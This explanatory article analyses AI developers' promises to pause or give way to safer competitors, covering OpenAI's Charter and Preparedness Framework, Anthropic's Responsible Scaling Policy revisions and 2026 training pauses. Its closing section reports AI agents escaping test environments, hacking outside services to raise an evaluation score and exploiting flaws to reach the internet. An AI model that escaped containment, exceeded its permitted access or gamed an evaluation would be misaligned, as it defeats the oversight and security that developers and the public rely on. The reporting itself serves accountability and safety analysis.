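# Promises by AI developers to stop or give way to a safer competitor: triggers, enforcement and track record

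## What it means to promise to give way

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. They compete with one another, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some have also promised to give way under a stated condition, which means they would stop, slow down, or help a competitor instead of racing it. OpenAI made the best-known promise in its 2018 Charter, committing to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to start assisting it.

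The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. In late 2026 they were close in capability. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch's figure of about seven months for the average Chinese lag, and adds that the true gap is probably a little larger because American companies hold back their best models before release.

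### Why a developer that wants to slow down may still race

People inside these companies have said they want to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." More than 1,300 employees across all American frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

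A collective action problem discourages developers from slowing down. A developer that slows down alone bears the whole cost, while everybody benefits from the lower chance of an AI disaster, including the rivals that kept going. Suppose there are five developers, that a three-month delay costs each one that makes it 10 units of profit, and that the added safety from each delay is worth 4 units to each of the five. If all five delay, each loses 10 and gains 20, so all are better off than if none had delayed. If one delays alone, it loses 10 and gains only 4. Even if the other four have agreed to delay, the fifth does better by carrying on, because it gains 16 without losing any profit, compared with a net gain of 10 if it joins them.

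The figure of 4 may be too generous, because a delay makes the world safer only if nobody else promptly builds what the developer held back. In early 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave this as a reason. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says each week a developer holds back gives rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. She expects this disadvantage to grow as AI takes over more of the research. Today a one-month pause puts a developer about a month behind. If a rival had AI that could do all the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, it might make several months' worth of progress in that month, and the gap would keep widening.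 This is a conjecture about systems that do not exist yet. Fist and Khan think it possible that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns will hold progress to its current rate even as automation spreads, though they consider an acceleration more likely as developers approach full automation.

If a developer slows down, how far a rival would take its place depends on the rival. Chinese developers make some of their progress by following American ones closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). ChinaTalk reports an estimate that distillation saves them about six and a half months. If American companies held models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the American lead might barely shrink. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about China, but it does little to address Anthropic's worries about OpenAI or Google.

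Amodei has a different answer, which he calls a "race to the top". A developer that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers, and competitors then copy the practice. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. It is unclear how a company that yields the lead could still get much of this effect.

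### The parts of a conditional commitment

A conditional commitment is a promise made in advance to act in a stated way if a stated condition comes true. On paper it offers a way out of the arithmetic above. If each of the five developers binds itself to delay provided that the other four do, nobody can end up delaying alone, and nobody can collect the 16 by staying out. The choice is then between all delaying, worth 10 to each, and none delaying, worth nothing. (Formal models add conditions of their own; in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, a mutual pause between states becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks.)

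Whether any of this works outside the arithmetic depends on the wording. Consider an invented developer, Alder, which publishes the following undertaking about an invented competitor, Birch:

> If an independent panel finds that Birch will probably build AGI within two years, and that its safety practices are at least as good as ours, we will end our own frontier training within 30 days and lend Birch our safety staff. This promise lapses if a third developer is within six months of Birch and has not promised the same. If we break it, the $1 billion we have placed in escrow will go to a fund for safety research.

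| Part | In Alder's promise | What a vaguer text would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Alder | Whether a parent company or a later owner must honour it |
| To whom | The public at large | Who may complain, or sue, if Alder does nothing |
| Trigger | Birch will probably build AGI within two years and is at least as safe | What "close to AGI" and "safe" mean |
| Promised act | End frontier training, lend safety staff | Whether smaller training runs and product work may go on |
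| Who decides | An independent panel | Whether Alder may judge its own case |
| Release clause | A third developer is close behind and has not promised the same | How easily Alder can find a way out |
| Penalty | Loss of $1 billion | Why Alder would comply if breaking the promise paid better |

Even this text has weaknesses. Birch has agreed to nothing and might not want Alder's staff. The panel cannot judge Birch's safety practices unless Birch gives it access. A billion dollars is also small compared with what first place might be worth.

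A loose release clause can undo the rest of the promise, because a developer can use a clause with no number in it to excuse nearly any decision to carry on. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework (a developer's published policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities) in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states, or projects in those states that have not slowed down will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them seemed to have a clear answer.

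### What giving way can consist of

The mildest step is to delay the release of a finished model. This can still set the developer back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A delay also provides limited safety, because the company can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, and thieves can steal it before release. ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, since capabilities grow just as fast inside the company.

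A pause in training goes further, because the next model is not built. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Such a pause can be partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time.

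A developer can also keep training models but slow the research that makes later models more capable. Amodei uses "pacing" in roughly this sense, to mean that capabilities grow more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but nobody halts. Under a policy adopted in November 2026, for example, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant as a first brake on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Tech Trenches objects that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities research.

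Assisting a rival is a much larger step than any pause. A developer can resume work after a pause, but once it has given a competitor its engineers, computing power or unpublished methods, it cannot take the knowledge back, whatever it later learns about that competitor. A merger goes further, because the developer ceases to exist as a separate company. It requires the other side's agreement and normally that of the developer's own shareholders.

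Both acts also leave fewer independent developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, say they value competition partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. By that standard, stopping to help a rival has a drawback that a temporary pause does not, even if the rival is careful.

### "If a safer rival is ahead" and "if the others stop too"

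Alder's promise depends on a safer rival being ahead. Under this kind of promise, one company withdraws so that a careful developer can finish without being chased. This can work even if no other company makes a promise, although a third developer close behind would remove much of the benefit, which is why Alder has its release clause. The promise is hard to apply because somebody must judge that the rival is both close to AGI and at least as safe, and the promisor has a strong incentive to decide otherwise. Sincere belief is another obstacle. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding theory as the view that the company could lower the overall risk from AI by taking part. People who believe this about their own company will not easily conclude that a competitor should take its place.

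In the other kind of promise, a developer agrees to stop only if everyone else does too. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares this to the yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers must slow down and none may overtake. It adds that AI developers had no formal agreement of this kind in August 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a month later Altman discussed with OpenAI's staff a voluntary pause that the company might coordinate with rival laboratories.

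A developer that promises to stop only if every rival does the same need not rate anyone's safety, and it does not lose its place. The weakness is that a single refusal releases everyone. Tech Trenches dismissed an Anthropic pledge of this kind, made in June 2026, as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. That may be too harsh. A company that would truly stop if the others did, and says so, tells governments that a general rule would meet less resistance. But a company that expects a rival to refuse can say the same thing without expecting to stop, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

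Such a promise must also specify who "the others" are. If they include Chinese companies, governments have to be involved, and the pause has to hold for its full length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so the longer the pause has run, the faster a side that secretly restarts can reach the frontier at which development stopped.

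### Promises that become costly later

A developer usually makes such a promise when the trigger looks remote. It gives up almost nothing at that stage and may benefit immediately; Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. But a trigger tied to AGI is met when AGI looks near, which is when the developer would lose the most by giving up its place in the race.

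By then the company may have different owners. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, UA.News reports, and the investors who bought those shares had made no such promise. Its prospectus warned them that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Managers change too, and a successor who inherits the promise may not share the reasons for it, but must still justify the losses to a board and workforce that formed while the company was racing its competitors.

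Anthropic weakened one of its own promises under this pressure. Its 2023 policy required it to stop training if a model reached a given capability threshold, unless it could be certain that the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this requirement in 2026 with more flexible responses, which a board member preferred to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

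The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the change as part of a trend in which frontier developers weaken their safety commitments as profit incentives grow. Kaplan's explanation, that stopping would have helped nobody, is compatible with this. When rivals are moving fast, pausing is less useful and does more harm to the business, so the company could have had both a good reason and a self-interested one. Its public statements do not show which weighed more. The episode does show that nothing in the 2023 promise was strong enough to hold the company to it once its leaders had changed their minds.

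Anthropic has since been more careful about what it promises. Amodei presents the November 2026 measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This is more candid, but it gives rivals and the public less to rely on.

### What the evidence has to settle

It may be hard to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this and then stop. The same doubt applies to triggers such as "close to AGI" and "safer than us", particularly when the developer that made the promise decides whether they have been met.

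It can be hard for outsiders to check whether a developer has kept its promise. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted the idea, but Mowshowitz says neither has yet given evaluators the full access it promised.

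It is not obvious who could sue a developer for breaking a promise made in a charter or a blog post. The legal risk is much clearer for a false statement in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something. Amodei himself says that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public, and he wants legislation.

Frontier AI developers provide only partial evidence of whether companies keep promises like these, because they have existed for only a few years and their most demanding triggers may never have been met. Makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and refrigerants faced comparable choices decades ago, and enough time has passed to see what they did.

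## What AI developers have promised in writing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a stop-and-assist clause a few lines long. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

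### The stop-and-assist clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" in the Charter. If it means sharing OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, almost any developer can qualify by adopting similar language. If it means that the project's AI system will reliably act on human values, the standard is far higher, and a project that met it would have solved much of the problem that makes the race dangerous.

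"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude and doesn't compare the other project with OpenAI, though it is easy to remember the clause as a promise to give way to a safer competitor. Read literally, a project that took safety seriously but was worse at it than OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant that, so whoever applies the clause has to add a condition such as "and at least as careful as we are". OpenAI will make that judgment itself, because it appointed no outside judge.

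The clause "comes close to building AGI before we do" can be read in two ways. It may require a rival to be close while OpenAI is still some way off. With American developers a few months apart, as they were in late 2026, that would seldom happen, so the clause would hardly ever apply in the kind of race that OpenAI said it feared. Alternatively, it may be enough that a rival is close and OpenAI has not finished yet. Several rivals could then qualify at once, and OpenAI gave no rule for choosing which of them to help.

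The promised action is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI promised to stop competing with "this project", so on a narrow reading it could go on training models, selling products and competing with everyone else. The assistance it promised might mean anything from sharing a few safety papers to handing over its data centres.

The phrase about case-by-case agreements may weaken the promise most. An agreement needs the rival's consent, and OpenAI did not specify whether it would stop during the talks or what it would do if they failed. A sceptic could say that OpenAI has only promised to negotiate. In defence of the wording, nobody in 2018 could have known who the rival would be, and terms that suited a small non-profit laboratory would not suit a government or a company like Google.

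The example trigger is hedged with "typical" and "might", so OpenAI could argue that a different trigger applies even if this one is met. OpenAI did not say whose estimate of the odds would count, and people disagree about whether a rival has already met the condition. The two-year horizon does make sense, though, because help that arrives two months before a rival finishes would be worth very little.

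Unlike Alder's invented undertaking, the clause has no designated decision-maker, no penalty and no release clause. Without a release clause, it is unusually strict on paper. Read literally, it would oblige OpenAI to give way to one careful project even if a careless third developer were close behind. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the goal, which supports the clause. But it also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. That is a reason to race until the clause applies, and anyone inside the company who did not want to stop could cite it.

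### The April 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause appears under none of them. In the closest passage, Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts", so that OpenAI has dealt with serious safety or social problems before it goes further.

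This differs from the 2018 clause in almost every part. OpenAI made a commitment then, whereas Altman now states an expectation, which a company can hold for years without having to act on it. The trigger is now an unsolved safety problem, regardless of who is ahead, and OpenAI keeps its place in the field while everyone works on the problem. The new sentence reaches further in one respect, because it allows for a halt even when no rival is close to AGI. Altman's September 2026 discussion with staff of a pause coordinated with rivals fits this sentence much better than it fits the Charter.

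Altman also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he does not mention the Charter or explain why he left the clause out. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the document as a rewrite of the company's principles, with less about AGI and long-term risks and more about economic benefits and political questions. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, about two months later. The clause there had the same wording as the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

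OpenAI had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it in the newer text. A rival that wanted to rely on the clause could cite the older document, but OpenAI could respond by citing the newer one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published on 19 September 2023, set up a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. According to Firstpost, Anthropic promised to pause training if its own models became too capable for those safeguards. Unlike the promises to give way to a competitor, this one did not depend on a rival's progress.

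Nobody could describe all the levels in 2023, so Anthropic also promised to define each level by the time it reached the one before ("define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3"). This mattered because a promise to pause at a given level means little if nobody has written down what that level is.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not published a definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model is nearing a threshold,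 and that the current policy did not include them.

Part of this dispute is about when Anthropic dropped the promise. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the decision under 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, so having to define each level in advance would add needless complexity. This is reasonable, since a model might be close to the threshold for biological weapons and far from the one for automated research. But the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) summarises the same revision without mentioning the dropped promise, and Obsolete found the change only in a marked-up PDF linked from that page. Anthropic did disclose the change weeks before the promise came due, but in a place where few readers would look.

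Anthropic made smaller changes of the same kind in other revisions. In the October 2024 revision, it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025, shortly before Opus 4 came out, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons are good. It also tightened the policy in places, such as by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

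Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company can change the policy whenever it likes. The chief executive and a designated officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep itself accountable. However, Anthropic designed this procedure, and nobody to whom it made the promise has a vote.

### Version 3.0: a pause only with a lead, or with careful rivals

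Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 (24 February 2026) as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards are in the industry list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The remaining pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic must also delay if there is strong evidence that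 every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These duties do not cover the ordinary race, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no lead that would let it delay and no set of careful rivals to match, so it may continue. It may also continue when the evidence is unclear, because both duties depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information. It gives no figure for a significant lead.

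"Highly capable" is also defined narrowly, as AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would call for other safeguards, but would not by itself trigger a delay.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July text makes clear that progress has to speed up compared with the past, not just be much faster than it would be without AI tools. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR was comparing progress with and without AI help, its finding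 would not be enough to cross the threshold.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument for removing the promise is the collective action problem. It adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, it removed the promise before it had done any harm. That may have been prudent, and it is also much less embarrassing than breaking the promise once the trigger has arrived.

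GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another justification, that the old policy created a perverse incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means very costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a strong reason not to declare it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Nothing suggests that the decision was wrong, but such an incentive would matter in a close call like this. The same reasoning is an argument against any trigger that a company assesses itself, including those in the new appendix.

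Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author accepts that people had come to see the policy as a binding promise that Anthropic would pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the discussion of the post on LessWrong, a critic replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a "massive" change.

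Both have a point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause from version 2.2 under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, so an exception existed before the rewrite. But the old text required Anthropic to pause unless a rival's conduct triggered that exception, while the new one requires a pause only if its rivals are far behind or all careful. In a close race that reverses the outcome, so the critic is right to call the change massive, unless one assumes Anthropic would have used the old exception at the first opportunity.

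Since version 3.1 of April 2026, Anthropic has also stated that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix does not cover. These statements keep the option open but give outsiders nothing to hold the company to. Anthropic may publish more on this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's roadmap of 19 October 2026 included plans for a policy on the speed of AI research, separate from the safeguards on each model.

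### OpenAI's halt clause and its exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI would stop developing a model if its risk after safeguards was rated "critical", the level above "high". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz objected that this was too late, because by then OpenAI would already have built a critically dangerous model. He wanted OpenAI to stop once further training might plausibly produce one.

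OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, keeps a version of the rule for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The length of a halt therefore depends partly on how soon OpenAI can write a standard it finds acceptable. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

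The release clause, headed "Marginal risk", lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a given area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capabilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. The clause is narrower than Rodriguez's summary, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which she presents as OpenAI's own words.

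Under these conditions, a developer that secretly relaxed its safeguards would breach the framework. Two developers with the same clause also could not undercut each other in turn, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. Both could still weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of a third developer that had hardly any. The condition about overall risk does little to prevent this. Once one dangerous model is widely available, another adds less to the total risk, so the condition becomes easier to satisfy the worse the rival has behaved.

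OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. It weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and the protections on them. The duty of public acknowledgement does not apply to this step. A careless rival could therefore lead OpenAI to accept somewhat weaker safeguards without invoking the marginal risk clause.

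OpenAI's announcement of its 2025 framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for keeping risks low. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, found the structure more sensible than before but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

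In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The halt clause had its first serious test on 7 August, when OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused some of the work. Later that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

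OpenAI's redrafting of the rule may be innocent, since the company had announced in 2025 that it would update the text before reaching Critical. But it was redrafting the rule just as the rule began to constrain it. OpenAI's statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes pausing internal training or holding models back whenever the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. That trigger is simpler than the one in the framework, and only OpenAI can tell when it needs more time.

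### Seoul, and the wording of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Most other developers' frameworks stem from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Companies there promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets that level itself, so the promise is less absolute than it sounds.

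Stelling and colleagues found that the companies have barely defined the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of them states what probability of such an outcome it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell when that point has been reached. Six signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

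Meta has clearly committed to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. This condition is in effect a release clause. If a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Meta can continue without lowering any standard or announcing anything.

xAI's undertaking is weaker. It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so even when xAI itself finds a risk unjustifiable, it has promised only that it might act. xAI had put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and took them out of the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

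Google DeepMind relies heavily on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". It calls its thresholds for the risk that a model pursues its own goals exploratory, and declines to attach any level of acceptable risk to them. It specifies some things better than its competitors, including the level of security that each dangerous capability would require. But that promise covers protecting a model from theft and doesn't specify when Google would stop.

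### Scoring the promises to halt

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and gave reasons for all 780 scores, which two other researchers checked for consistency. A company got less credit for writing "we may consider" than for "we will".

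One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy to pause development if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, which on this scale means decent information with important gaps. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, scored 25% or less. OpenAI lost credit because its halt clause does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic lost credit because its policy was less firmly worded on deployment than on training.

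The ranking warrants some caution. Oddly, xAI's "may temporarily" scored as high as OpenAI's "halt further development" in a study meant to mark down discretionary language. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that reasonable people might disagree. The broad finding is more robust, since even a generous reader would struggle to find a firm, complete commitment to halt in the quoted passages. Across all criteria, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

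The scores are also out of date for at least one company. The researchers gave Anthropic 50% for version 2.2 of its policy, based on a commitment to pause that the company replaced in February 2026. They also scored documents rather than conduct. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or it may ignore the framework, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the report on evaluation results that it had committed to share.

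The table sets out the main promises in their most recent known wording.

| Promise | Trigger | Promised act | Who decides | Release clause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, stop-and-assist clause (2018) | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | Stop competing with it and assist it | Not stated | None | Online in June 2026, but absent from the April 2026 principles |
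| OpenAI, *Our principles* (2026) | Serious safety or social problems remain unsolved | Work with governments and other AGI efforts before going further | Not stated | None needed, as it is only an expectation | Published April 2026 |
| Anthropic, original pause (2023) | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Pause training or hold back the model | Anthropic | In version 2.2, a rival reaches the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards | Replaced in February 2026 |
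| Anthropic, pause when ahead (2026) | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Anthropic | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | In version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Anthropic, pause when rivals are careful (2026) | Strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk | Delay until it matches their precautions | Anthropic | A single careless rival | In version 3.4, July 2026 |
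| OpenAI, halt at Critical (2025) | A model reaches the Critical level | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee | A rival lacks comparable safeguards, subject to conditions | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The company cannot keep a risk below the level it calls intolerable | Do not develop or deploy the model | Each company | None tied to rivals | Six signatories had no framework when SaferAI checked |
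| Meta, framework | Safeguards fail for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Stop development | Meta | The same threat is already possible without Meta's model | As scored by SaferAI |
| xAI, framework | Risks are material and unjustifiable | Possibly shut the system down for a time | xAI | None needed, as the act is optional | Final version of August 2025 |

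## What developers did in 2026 when holding back was costly

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training runs and finished models, and both acknowledged that they lost ground to competitors as a result. OpenAI paused training after its models broke out of their test environments. No such incident preceded Anthropic's longest delay. Neither company stopped to let a competitor finish first.

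### OpenAI's pauses

In July, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a controlled test environment. They hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training.

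OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes. OpenAI paused because of the July attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to the company's *Path to Astra*, while smaller runs continued.

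OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, an expense that continues after the pause. The rest of the company's research seems to have continued at full speed, though. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. That number doesn't measure the size of the experiments, so the biggest runs could still have been delayed, but it suggests that the pause covered a narrow part of OpenAI's work.

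The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to move between systems and reach the live internet.

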